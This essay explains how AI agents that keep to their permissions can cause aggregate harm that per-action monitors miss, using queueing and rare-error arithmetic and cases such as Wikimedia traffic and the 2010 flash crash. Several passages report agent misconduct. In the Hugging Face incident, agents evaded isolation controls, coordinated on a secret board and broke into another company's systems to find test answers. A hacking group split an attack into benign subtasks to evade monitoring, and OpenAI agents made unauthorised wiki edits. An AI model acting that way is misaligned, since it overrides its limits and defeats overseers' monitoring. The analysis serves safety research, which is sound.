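# How AI agents that keep to their permissions can cause harm at scale, and why monitoring misses it

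## Agents, permissions and monitors

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It plans a step, acts through software tools such as a web browser, observes the result, and repeats until it has finished its task. People and companies now give agents routine work, along with permissions, which are rules about what an agent may do and where. An agent can keep to all of its permissions, do exactly what its owner asked, and still contribute to harm, because some harms arise only when many actions combine.

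Suppose a shopper who wants a refrigerator asks an AI agent to track its price at a small online retailer. The agent has permission only to load the retailer's public product page. It does so every five minutes, or 288 times a day, which is a negligible load for any web server. If 20,000 shoppers do the same, the retailer receives 5.76 million requests a day, an average of 67 per second. If its server can handle only 50 per second, pages slow down and then fail to load for everyone, including customers trying to buy something. No agent has malfunctioned or exceeded its permissions, and an inspector who examined any single request would find an ordinary visit to a public page.

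In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case, in which a misconfigured price-monitoring agent floods another company's API (the interface through which programs query a service). An engineer can stop that flood by correcting the agent's settings. None of the 20,000 shoppers' agents is faulty, so there is no such error to correct, and switching off any one of them reduces the server's load by only one request every five minutes.

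### Agents and their operators

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model with software built around it. The model plans, and a program called the harness turns its output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. Other software, called the scaffold, supplies tools and memory. The loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that answers once and stops. If a page fails to load, for example, the price-checker can wait, retry or look for another page without being told which. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its permissions. The price-checker's operator is the shopper.

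Operators usually state a goal and leave the method open. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) calls this underspecification and lists it among four characteristics that make a system more agentic. The other three are acting on the world without a human in between, behaving as though pursuing a measurable objective, and planning over long periods. The shopper asked the agent to watch a price but didn't specify how often to check it. The agent chose every five minutes, thousands of other agents separately chose the same interval, and nobody chose the resulting total of 67 requests per second.

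There are few firm counts of how many agents run at the same time. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million of them, active or idle. According to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly one for every 88 agents. Reid and colleagues treat this gap as evidence that some of the identities are fabricated. Gartner, a market research firm cited by Chocron and colleagues, estimated that under 5% of enterprise applications had task-specific agents in 2025 and expects 40% to have them by the end of 2026. Neither the Moltbook count nor Gartner's figures measure simultaneous activity, but 20,000 price-checkers seems a modest assumption in comparison.

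### How a permission check works

A permission settles whether a given agent may perform a given action on a given resource. When an agent tries to act, software that guards the resource takes three inputs and returns one answer:

allow(agent, action, resource) = yes or no

The permission check allows price-checker 4,117 to read the refrigerator's product page but not to change the refrigerator's price. The check has no input for how many times the agent has already loaded the page, what it did just before, or what the other 19,999 agents are doing in the same second, so it approves the five-millionth request of the day just as it approved the first.

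Real systems often add to this basic form. Some rules carry conditions, such as access during office hours only, and many services impose a rate limit, a cap on how many actions a party may take in a given time. These limits commonly apply to each account separately. Under a limit of one request per second per account, each price-checker would use a third of one per cent of its allowance. Reid and colleagues write that when an agent starts another agent, the new one should generally receive a subset of its parent's permissions. This stops the new agent from doing anything its parent could not do but, like a per-account rate limit, it doesn't limit the number of agents.

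A well-behaved agent stays within its permissions and pursues the task its operator set, without deception or outside manipulation. Aggregate harm is harm that many actions produce together, where nobody would judge any single action harmful. A well-behaved agent can still take single actions that are harmful. Chocron and colleagues imagine a customer-retention agent, told to reduce cancellations, that discovers guilt-laden messages work and escalates into harassment. Such an agent might never exceed its permissions, but each harassing message harms the person who reads it. The harm is therefore not aggregate, and a reviewer who read the messages could catch it.

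### What ordinary monitoring consists of

Monitoring starts with logs, which record what an agent did and when. In the system that Chocron and colleagues model, the vendor that hosts the language model stores the input, output, time, session and account for every call. A person or a program then has to read the logs to detect anything. Classifiers do part of that reading. They are programs, often language models themselves, that estimate whether one action or one conversation is harmful, such as a request for malware. Operators also set alerts, which notify someone when a count passes a threshold, such as ten failed logins from one account in a minute. For actions with larger consequences, such as a purchase, the harness can stop and wait for a human to approve.

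Much of this machinery works as a per-action monitor, which judges each action or conversation separately. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) calls current safeguards "pointwise" because they govern how one instance of a model responds to one input. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but its description fits classifiers and approval steps well. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson states that all the monitoring protocols he knows of follow the trajectories of individual agents. A trajectory is an agent's whole run, so such a monitor can catch a harmful sequence within one run, but it doesn't examine 20,000 runs together.

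These tools raise no alarm about the price-checkers, and none of them is making a mistake. The log entries are ordinary, the classifier passes each page load, and no account loads an unusual number of pages. If an agent asked its shopper for permission to load a product page, the shopper would rightly say yes. Approval also works only while reviewers keep pace with the agents. Reid and colleagues list agents acting faster than humans can scrutinise them as one of the conditions that make failures more likely.

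The retailer is better placed to notice the problem, because an alert on its server's total load counts requests from everyone and would go off. But the retailer still wouldn't know whose agents were behind it. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. The party that suffers the harm sees the traffic but not the model calls or the vendor account behind it, while the vendor sees the calls and the account but not what the agent did in the outside world. Each shopper sees one agent working properly. An overloaded server is at least a visible failure. When many people each lose a little, there may be nobody measuring the total.

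### The argument

The general claim can be set out in four steps:

1. Operators grant permissions one action at a time, and the usual check takes no account of how often an action happens, in what order, or what other agents are doing.
2. Some harms depend on totals, rates or combinations of actions.
3. Designers test, and operators watch, mostly single agents.
4. Such harms can therefore arise, and go unnoticed, although every agent keeps every rule.

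The idea is older than today's agents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents leaves out structural risk, in which a technology that behaves as intended changes the situation around it for the worse. Their example was the contested thesis that Europe's interlocking railway timetables helped bring on the First World War by forcing quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. Chan and colleagues applied similar reasoning to agentic systems, warning that actions which seem inconsequential one by one can be destructive in aggregate. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) catalogued the risks that appear when many agents interact.

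A permission rule whose only input is a single request can allow or block price-checkers on the product page, but it cannot enforce a limit such as "at most 50 per second in total". Harm from the combined effect of many permitted actions may already have occurred. Chan and colleagues point to evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm might have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States.

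Hammond and colleagues tested conflicting driving rules in a small laboratory experiment. They fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model (trained it further on specialised examples) to follow the American protocol of yielding to the right for emergency vehicles, and a second to follow an Indian convention of yielding to the left. GPT-4 Vision described road scenes to both models, and each chose its action. The fine-tuned models failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Testing either model alone against the rule it had learned would not have revealed the conflict. The researchers created the conflict deliberately, and the models are old, so the experiment shows that models that work correctly alone can fail together, but not how often this happens.

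The claim about testing and watching is the easiest to overturn because it describes current practice, which changes. In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that developers build and test AI systems in isolation. Eighteen months later Anderson looked at system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model, and found very little on groups of agents beyond a competitive business simulation called Vending Bench Arena and some basic multi-agent capability tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further, claiming that single-agent evaluations cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks between agents. "Cannot" is probably too strong, since someone who knew both driving rules could have foreseen the clash on paper, but a single-agent test does lack information about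 the other agents.

An operator's tests of its own agent do not reveal how many other people have deployed the same one. Companies reasonably point out that they usually deploy a single agent. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that organisations rarely connect agents to one another by design. Agents that deal with customers tended to have narrow tasks, often with only one agent active at a time. On that evidence, testing one agent comes close to testing the whole system. But agents can affect one another without being connected by design. The price-checkers belong to 20,000 separate operators and exchange no messages, and they affect one another only through the server they share. Reid and colleagues also caution that a company can misjudge its position when a customer or supplier starts using an agent to deal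 with it.

The conclusion is that such harm can happen. It leaves open how often the harm occurs and how bad it gets, and in early 2025 there was little evidence of actual cases. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in *New Report*, its announcement of the work by Hammond and colleagues, that most of the dynamics in the catalogue had not yet emerged.

### Misuse and rule-breaking

To a monitor that judges each action separately, deliberate misuse can look much like the price-checkers' activity. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, GTG-1002, had used its Claude models for cyber espionage. Chocron and colleagues put the number of targets at roughly thirty. According to Anderson, the group had Claude split the campaign into benign-looking subtasks and assign them to other Claude agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the attack in its parts. Unlike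 the price-checkers, the group intended the combined effect. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest telling such cases apart by asking whether a change in one party's behaviour would significantly reduce the chance of harm. It would have with GTG-1002, whereas persuading one shopper to stop price-checking changes almost nothing.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 falls outside the argument because the agents exceeded their permissions and departed from their assigned task. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations of several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, largely to find answers to their test. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized"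 in its recorded reasoning before the group went ahead. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate 91-page analysis that concentrates on the secret message board where the agents collaborated.

The incident is also poor evidence about what monitors miss, since Anderson notes that OpenAI had intentionally disabled monitoring systems during the evaluations. A working per-action monitor would have had many harmful actions to detect, because using someone else's credentials to enter a company's servers is harmful even if an agent does it only once.

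## Volume: rare errors and overloaded systems

Agents that keep to their permissions still make mistakes, and when they take millions of actions a day, a mistake too rare to show up in testing can happen hundreds of times a day. Agents can also cause harm without making any mistakes, by using up capacity that many people share, such as a server's processing time or an editor's reading time. Making price-checking agents more accurate, for example, would not reduce how often they load a retailer's page.

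### How rare errors add up

Suppose a developer runs an agent through 10,000 test tasks and sees no failures. The true failure rate might still be above zero. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n tests without a failure, which here is 3 in 10,000.

The derivation is short. If each task fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n tasks succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

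(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. With n = 10,000, a failure rate above 3 in 10,000 would have produced at least one failure in the test more than 95% of the time. A test with no failures makes such a rate implausible, but it doesn't rule out lower ones.

At a million actions a day, a failure rate of at most 3 in 10,000 means at most 300 failures a day. The real number could be 30 or zero. To lower that limit to one a day, the developer would need to run three million tests without a failure, as many actions as the deployed agents take in three days. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones. If they are easier, the true rate could be above the limit.

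Some errors of this kind are too small to notice individually. Suppose each price-checker misreads the refrigerator's price once in 10,000 page loads and tells its shopper that the price has dropped. An agent that loads the page 288 times a day makes this mistake about once every five weeks, and a shopper who gets one false alert will probably forget it. But 20,000 such agents load the page 5.76 million times a day and send 576 false alerts, nearly all on different accounts. The retailer's staff then have to deal with hundreds of customers asking for a price the retailer never offered.

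Other rare errors, such as deleting the wrong folder, are serious even if they happen only once. They fit the definition of aggregate harm less well, because a per-action monitor has a fair chance of catching them. Volume still matters, though. If agents made 300 such deletions a day, a monitor that caught 99% of them would miss three.

### Forecasting failures from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the gap between evaluations, which typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, and deployed models, which process billions a day. A language model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the five-hundredth try. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, therefore estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces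 the unwanted behaviour on any given attempt. This estimate gives a developer more information than whether the agent passed a test.

If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each runs once, the chance of at least one bad output is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a given behaviour, a million queries have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. Jones, Tong and colleagues also found in their data that the combined risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the behaviour.

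Their forecasting method uses the riskiest queries in a small test to estimate how much riskier the worst queries in a larger set would be. They convert each query's risk, a probability p, into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against how rare such scores are in the test. The points tend to fall close to a straight line, which they extend to estimate the risk of queries too rare to have appeared. Statisticians use the same branch of mathematics, extreme value theory, to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

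To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to obtain instructions for making it. When they used 900 queries to forecast how likely the riskiest of 90,000 was to obtain instructions, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Forecasts of the combined chance across a whole deployment were less accurate, missing by a factor of about 20 on average when based on 1,000 queries. A developer could use such a forecast as a warning, but not as an estimate of how many failures to expect.

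Those queries were attempts at misuse, but another experiment in the study comes closer to ordinary deployment. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler statistical method. The researchers acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

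The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million, which nobody has checked. The method also assumes that deployment queries are similar in kind to test queries, but users' requests change as models improve.

### Harm from ordinary instructions

People phrase requests in far more ways than a developer can test, and some harmless phrasings lead agents to take harmful actions. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoElicit, a tool that searches for such phrasings. The study covers computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen as a person would. Its starting tasks come from OSWorld, a standard set of everyday computer jobs.

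The search has two stages. In the first, a language model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during a task and slightly rewords the instruction to make that harm more likely, without asking for it. Three other models score the reworded instructions and discard any that are unrealistic or openly malicious. This left 361 starting instructions across 66 tasks. In the second stage, an agent carries out the instruction and another model examines the run. If nothing harmful happened, the tool revises the wording and tries again, up to ten times. In one example, an agent that was asked to set up a remote-login account with limited access instead turned on password login for the entire machine, making the machine easier to attack.

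Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, caused harm on 72.5% of the starting instructions involving the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications. OpenAI's Operator did so on 81.6% and 67.8%. The more capable Claude 4.5 Opus did no better, causing harm on about 86% of a sample of 120. Haiku caused harm that the tool rated as high or critical on roughly a tenth of the starting instructions. Researchers reviewed a sample of the flagged runs and confirmed 79.5% of them, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

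These percentages don't measure how often agents cause harm in daily use, because the tool was designed to elicit harm. Between 69% and 86% of its successes needed at least one revision of the first wording. The team also ran the original, unaltered tasks five times each and, for its main Haiku and Operator results, kept only tasks with no harm in any run. But five harmless runs are weak evidence that a task is safe, because the equation behind the rule of three, solved exactly for n = 5, allows a failure rate of up to 45% on any one task at 95% confidence.

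The study does show that harmful rewordings of ordinary requests exist, that ten attempts are often enough to find one, and that many cause harm with more than one agent. Jones, Zhang and colleagues took 117 instructions that people had verified as causing harm and ran each one three times on seven other agents. Between 35% and 54% of the instructions caused harm at least once, depending on the agent. Vague requests to clean up files repeatedly caused harm because agents deleted more than the user meant. With millions of users, somebody will type such a phrase even if the developer never tested it.

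### Why the last few requests do most of the damage

Overload, the other way that volume causes harm, begins before a system is full. A server that can process 100 requests per second has room for 99, yet at 99 it is slow, because requests arrive irregularly and some have to wait. For a simple queue, the average time a request spends waiting and being processed is:

mean time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

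With a capacity of 100 requests per second, the formula gives these results:

| Arrivals per second | Spare capacity per second | Mean time in system | Time to clear a backlog of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.02 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 90 | 10 | 0.1 seconds | 1 second |
| 99 | 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds |

Raising arrivals from 50 to 90 a second lengthens the average time by 0.08 seconds. Raising them by another nine, to 99, lengthens it by 0.9 seconds, more than eleven times as much. The last column shows why. If a chance burst leaves ten requests waiting, the server can clear them only with the capacity that new arrivals don't use. At 50 arrivals a second this takes a fifth of a second, but at 99 it takes ten seconds, and another burst will probably come before then.

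Most of this delay falls on other people. When arrivals rise from 98 to 99 per second, the average time in the system doubles from half a second to one second. The additional request takes one second itself and delays each of the other 98 by half a second, adding 49 seconds of delay that its sender never notices. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the party whose action causes it. At 50 arrivals per second, an identical request would delay the others by about 0.02 seconds in total, some 2,400 times less.

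The formula gives the long-run average delay for a single server with random arrivals and varying processing times. Large websites run many servers, so the details differ, but delay still rises steeply as they approach capacity. Delays would be shorter if requests were evenly spaced and longer if agents all sent them at the same moment.

The retailer's server can handle 50 requests per second, and each price-checker sends one every 300 seconds. With 14,700 price-checkers and no other visitors, 49 requests arrive each second and the average request takes one second. Adding 270 agents, an increase of less than 2%, raises that average to ten seconds. At 15,000 agents, requests arrive as fast as the server can handle them, and beyond that the formula no longer applies because the queue never settles. With all 20,000, the backlog grows by about 1,000 requests a minute until visitors give up or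 the server fails, and agents that retry failed requests prolong the overload.

### Agents that compete for a queue

The price-checkers load the page at a fixed rate whatever the others do, but agents competing for something scarce each have a reason to ask more often. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that sent job requests 30 times a second. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

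Agents competing for the same slots have an incentive to poll more often. Suppose ten agents poll a queue equally often, and each free slot goes to the first agent to ask after it opens. Each agent gets a tenth of the slots. If one doubles its polling rate, it gets two elevenths, or 18%. If the other nine then double theirs, each returns to a tenth. The system now has twice as many requests to handle, and any agent that slows down alone gets fewer slots.

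The total of 117 jobs doesn't measure the damage, since a system with very little bandwidth would have accepted few jobs at any polling rate. The polling rate is more informative, because two programs polling 30 times a second would overload the retailer's server, which took 15,000 price-checkers to fill. The agents were assigned to submit jobs, and Anthropic attributes the flood to agents acting alike, not to any agent breaking a rule. Anthropic expects agents to behave less uniformly outside the laboratory than in its tests, because they will have more varied instructions and come from different developers.

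### Automated traffic on public websites

Public websites already receive heavy automated traffic, mostly from crawlers, which are programs that download pages in bulk. Crawlers usually follow a fixed script and aren't agents, but they show what happens when programs make large numbers of ordinary requests. GLAM-E Lab's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* reports that in late 2024, individual online cultural collections began describing servers that struggled and sometimes broke under traffic from bots gathering material to train AI models.

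The Wikimedia Foundation, the donor-funded non-profit behind Wikipedia, used 50% more bandwidth to deliver images and other media in April 2025 than in January 2024, largely because programs were collecting pictures for AI models, according to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper. Bots made about 35% of page views but accounted for 65% of the foundation's most expensive traffic, according to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia* (2025).

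The gap between 35% and 65% comes from caching. The foundation keeps copies of popular pages in caching centres near readers, which serve many human requests using few resources. Crawlers also fetch obscure pages that few people read, and those requests must go to a core data centre, which takes more resources. Taken at face value, the percentages mean that a bot's page view is more than three times as likely as a person's to be resource-intensive. A limit on the number of requests would not account for this difference.

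Many crawlers also break Wikimedia's rules. Anyone may crawl its sites within the limits of its robot policy. In March 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026) reported that the foundation blocked or slowed about 25% of automated requests, up to billions a day, for violating that policy. Some operators make their crawlers look like ordinary browsers or route them through people's home internet connections to avoid limits on any one source. The other 75% of automated requests include some from crawlers that escape detection, so not all of them are permitted use.

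Agents have now added to this load. In October 2026, after investigating its own systems, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that agents it believes OpenAI operated had sent millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages, and made hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets anyone search Wikimedia's database of facts (*OpenAI "rogue" agent activities found on Wikimedia projects*, 2026). The foundation said this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the service in May. During that outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

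Nobody has confirmed the connection. Gulf News reported in *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* that OpenAI said it was reviewing the activity with the Wikimedia Foundation but had not independently verified that its agents contributed. In engineers' notes on a 2026 overload of the query service, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) recorded that timeouts returned to their usual level once staff filtered out requests matching known scrapers. This suggests that automated traffic caused the timeouts, but it doesn't identify who sent it.

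Some of these agents edited wikis without the approval that Wikipedia requires of bots, and others tried to misuse a public note-taking tool to fetch data from other sites. The foundation also lists the heavy traffic as unauthorised activity. But each query to the service was of a kind open to everyone, and the possible harm came from hundreds of thousands of them. In a similarly mixed case in June 2026, OpenAI's agents swamped a United Nations website with search requests and then used "pushy tactics" to get at its data, according to Digital Trends' *Wikipedia says rogue OpenAI agents attacked its platforms and hammered its servers*.

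An earlier overload of the query service shows how hard it can be to find the cause. The Wikimedia Foundation's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) records two spikes in one day that could have caused slow responses, errors and timeouts for users. By the end of their shift, the engineers had found no "blatantly abusive traffic" with their usual tools and had begun searching the server's logs directly. The cause could have been many ordinary queries arriving together or an abusive source that the tools had missed.

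Selena Deckelmann, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief product and technology officer, said the foundation was already paying for the increased activity and that overloaded systems can shut out human visitors, according to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026).

### Submissions that people have to read

Editors, judges and grant reviewers also have limited time that many people share. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, argues that institutions relied on the effort of writing a story or a court filing to limit how many they received. Generative AI removes much of that effort for the sender, but the recipient still has as much to read in each submission.

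Schneier and Sanders' first example is Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine that stopped accepting stories in 2023. Its editors believed that many submitters had pasted the magazine's guidelines into a chatbot and sent in the output. The essay describes the same pattern at newspapers, academic journals, legislatures, employers and open-source software projects. They write that courts receive floods of AI-generated filings, particularly from people who represent themselves. The essay gives no counts, so it is better evidence of how widespread the problem is than of its size.

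The queue formula applies to people as well as servers. Suppose a panel can assess 100 applications a week. If 90 arrive each week, an application spends a tenth of a week in the system on average, and if 99 arrive, it spends a full week. If 110 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a week and reaches 520 after a year.

In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, announced a cap of six applications a year for each lead researcher. In its notice, the agency said one researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round, and warned that AI tools may have generated some of the applications it was receiving in bulk. That researcher had not exceeded a limit, because the agency had no cap at the time.

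The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, faced a flood of security reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless AI-generated text and that only about one in twenty described a real vulnerability. Each report took up the time of three or four members of a small security team. The maintainers had invited reports and offered money for valid ones, so sending one was permitted even if it was nonsense. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

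In most of these cases, a person asked a chatbot for text and chose to submit it. Agents can fill such a queue without a person choosing to submit anything. Anthropic had groups of agents work on a text-based fantasy game for 12 hours. The agents changed their shared code through pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody has to check and merge into the main version. In runs with 80 agents, those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those built on Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both groups closed few of them. Many of the requests conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them.

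Each of the 80 Opus 4.6 agents opened about one pull request an hour, which is a reasonable pace for a programmer. A human maintainer who spent ten minutes on each of the 980 pull requests would need more than 160 hours to review half a day's output. Newer models merged most of what they opened. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did this largely by keeping to their own files, while Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged its changes. The backlog was partly a weakness of particular models, and it shrank within a generation. But these agents worked in a private repository where they could merge their own changes. On a public project, volunteers usually decide what to merge, and newer models don't give them more time to review.

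### Useful volume and growing capacity

More submissions can also mean that more people can take part. Schneier and Sanders point out that wealthy people have long hired others to polish their job applications and write up their opinions persuasively. Well-funded researchers could pay for help with their papers, an expensive necessity for many whose first language isn't English. Chatbots now offer similar help to almost everyone. A court that receives more filings from people without lawyers may be hearing from some who previously had no practical way to make their case. Schneier and Sanders object to fraud, such as a lobbyist who writes many letters and passes them off as the views of separate citizens. Counting letters doesn't distinguish that lobbyist from a few hundred constituents who each used a chatbot once.

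The price-checkers are also useful to their shoppers. Treating all their traffic as abuse would deprive 20,000 people of a service to protect a small server, when the retailer could perhaps buy a bigger one. By the queue formula, doubling capacity from 100 to 200 requests a second, with 99 arriving each second, cuts the average time from one second to about a hundredth of a second. Wikimedia has taken a similar approach. In 2021 it launched a paid service for high-volume users, with guaranteed availability and a support team, as IBM's *Can humans and bots share the Internet?* describes. It also gives programs that identify themselves higher limits on its free interfaces.

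This reply is strongest where capacity is cheap and the heavy users pay for it. It is weaker where agents compete, because they may use up whatever capacity is added. If the system in Anthropic's experiment had accepted twice as many jobs, the 2.4 million requests would still have come to more than 10,000 per accepted job. Capacity that depends on people is also slow to expand, since a court can't hire and train judges as quickly as a company can rent servers.

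Some institutions now use AI to help with the reading. Courts use it to sort and process cases, and academic reviewers increasingly use it to evaluate papers. Clarkesworld eventually reopened and says it can tell human stories from machine-written ones well enough, though Schneier and Sanders doubt that any editor or technology can keep doing so.

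## Speed: effects that build before anyone can respond

A retailer that notices an overload can block some of the traffic, and a magazine can close submissions, but agents keep acting while people work out what is wrong and respond. The size of the harm therefore depends on how fast the agents act and how long it takes someone to stop them. The harm can also accelerate, because one agent's action may change the conditions that other agents respond to.

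### How much happens before a stop

Suppose a travel company runs 500 agents that search for hotel rooms. Each has permission to hold a room free of charge while a customer decides, and each places a hold every ten seconds, which makes 50 holds a second in total. Any one hold is harmless. Together they take so many rooms off sale that hotels appear full and other travellers give up. The number of holds the agents place before the company stops them is:

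actions before a stop = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

The response lasts 20 minutes if the hotels take 12 to notice and complain, the company's staff take six to find the cause and agree to stop, and switching off the agents takes two. In that time the agents place 60,000 holds. A team of 500 human travel agents, each placing a hold every ten minutes, would place 1,000 in the same time.

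A switch that halted every agent instantly would prevent the 6,000 holds placed in the last two minutes. Detecting the problem in half the time would prevent 18,000, and halving the agents' rate would prevent 30,000. The damage also depends on whether the company can undo the actions. It can release 60,000 holds fairly quickly, but it couldn't recall 60,000 emails.

### When people must approve each action

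The company could instead require a person to approve each action in advance. But if agents send 200 requests an hour and the reviewer handles 60, the backlog grows by 140 an hour. After an eight-hour day, 1,120 requests are waiting, and the reviewer would need almost 19 hours to clear them even if no more arrived.

A single reviewer could keep up only by spending 18 seconds on each request instead of a minute, or by reading 60 properly and approving the other 140 unread. Four reviewers could handle the load at a minute per request. If the company doubled its number of agents, it would need seven.

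If agents wait for an answer before doing anything else, the backlog stops growing, because a hundred agents can have at most 100 requests pending. But the agents can then complete only as many actions as the reviewer approves, which is 60 an hour instead of the 200 they could have completed. The company is paying for agents that are idle most of the time, which gives it a reason to allow more actions without approval.

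Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, which found that agent failures pose distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to step in. The arithmetic gives the time available for each request, but measuring how many bad requests reviewers approve when they have 18 seconds instead of 60 would require a study of reviewers at work.

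### Feedback between agents

The hotel calculation assumed that the agents placed holds at a constant rate, but each hold changes the availability that other agents see. A booking site that showed ten free rooms now shows two. An agent told to secure a good room has a reason to hold one immediately, and perhaps a second as a backup, which leaves even fewer for the next agent. This is feedback, in which actions change conditions in a way that prompts more actions.

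Suppose each hold prompts r further holds on average. The first hold leads to r more, those lead to r², and so on. If r is below 1, the total is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The total number of holds, including the first, is two when r is 0.5, ten when r is 0.9, and a hundred when r is 0.99. When r is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and the holds continue until the rooms run out or somebody intervenes. A system can therefore seem calm for a long time and then become unstable after a small change in how strongly agents react to one another.

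Delay also allows more harm when the agents are speeding up. If they start at 50 holds a second and double their rate every five minutes, they place about 325,000 holds in 20 minutes, compared with 60,000 at a constant rate. More than half of the 325,000 come in the last five minutes, so responding five minutes sooner would prevent most of them, compared with only a quarter of the holds at a constant rate.

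Feedback can also steady a system. When a share's price falls, some investors see a bargain and buy, which supports the price if enough of them do so in time. On 6 May 2010, too few bought in time to steady prices.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Markets had been nervous all day, largely because of economic news from Europe, according to *Crash Cart* (2010), a statement by CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton.

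At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund owned shares and wanted to protect itself against a fall in their price. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

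On an ordinary day, a rule like this slows a sale when the market is quiet. But trading volume includes every trade, even when the same firms pass the same contract back and forth. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within milliseconds and avoid holding much for long. They soon resold the contracts, often to one another. The regulators' staffs found that in one 14-second period these firms traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

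In his 2014 slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, the economist Albert Kyle attributes the faster selling to this "hot potato" volume. During the 36 minutes, trading volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. A program that keeps to 9% of volume sells eight times as fast when volume rises eightfold, even if the market has no more real buyers than before.

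By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. The buy orders still waiting covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, paused trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed the safeguard to act when a chain of stop orders (instructions to sell if the price drops to a set level) would move the E-mini by more than six index points.

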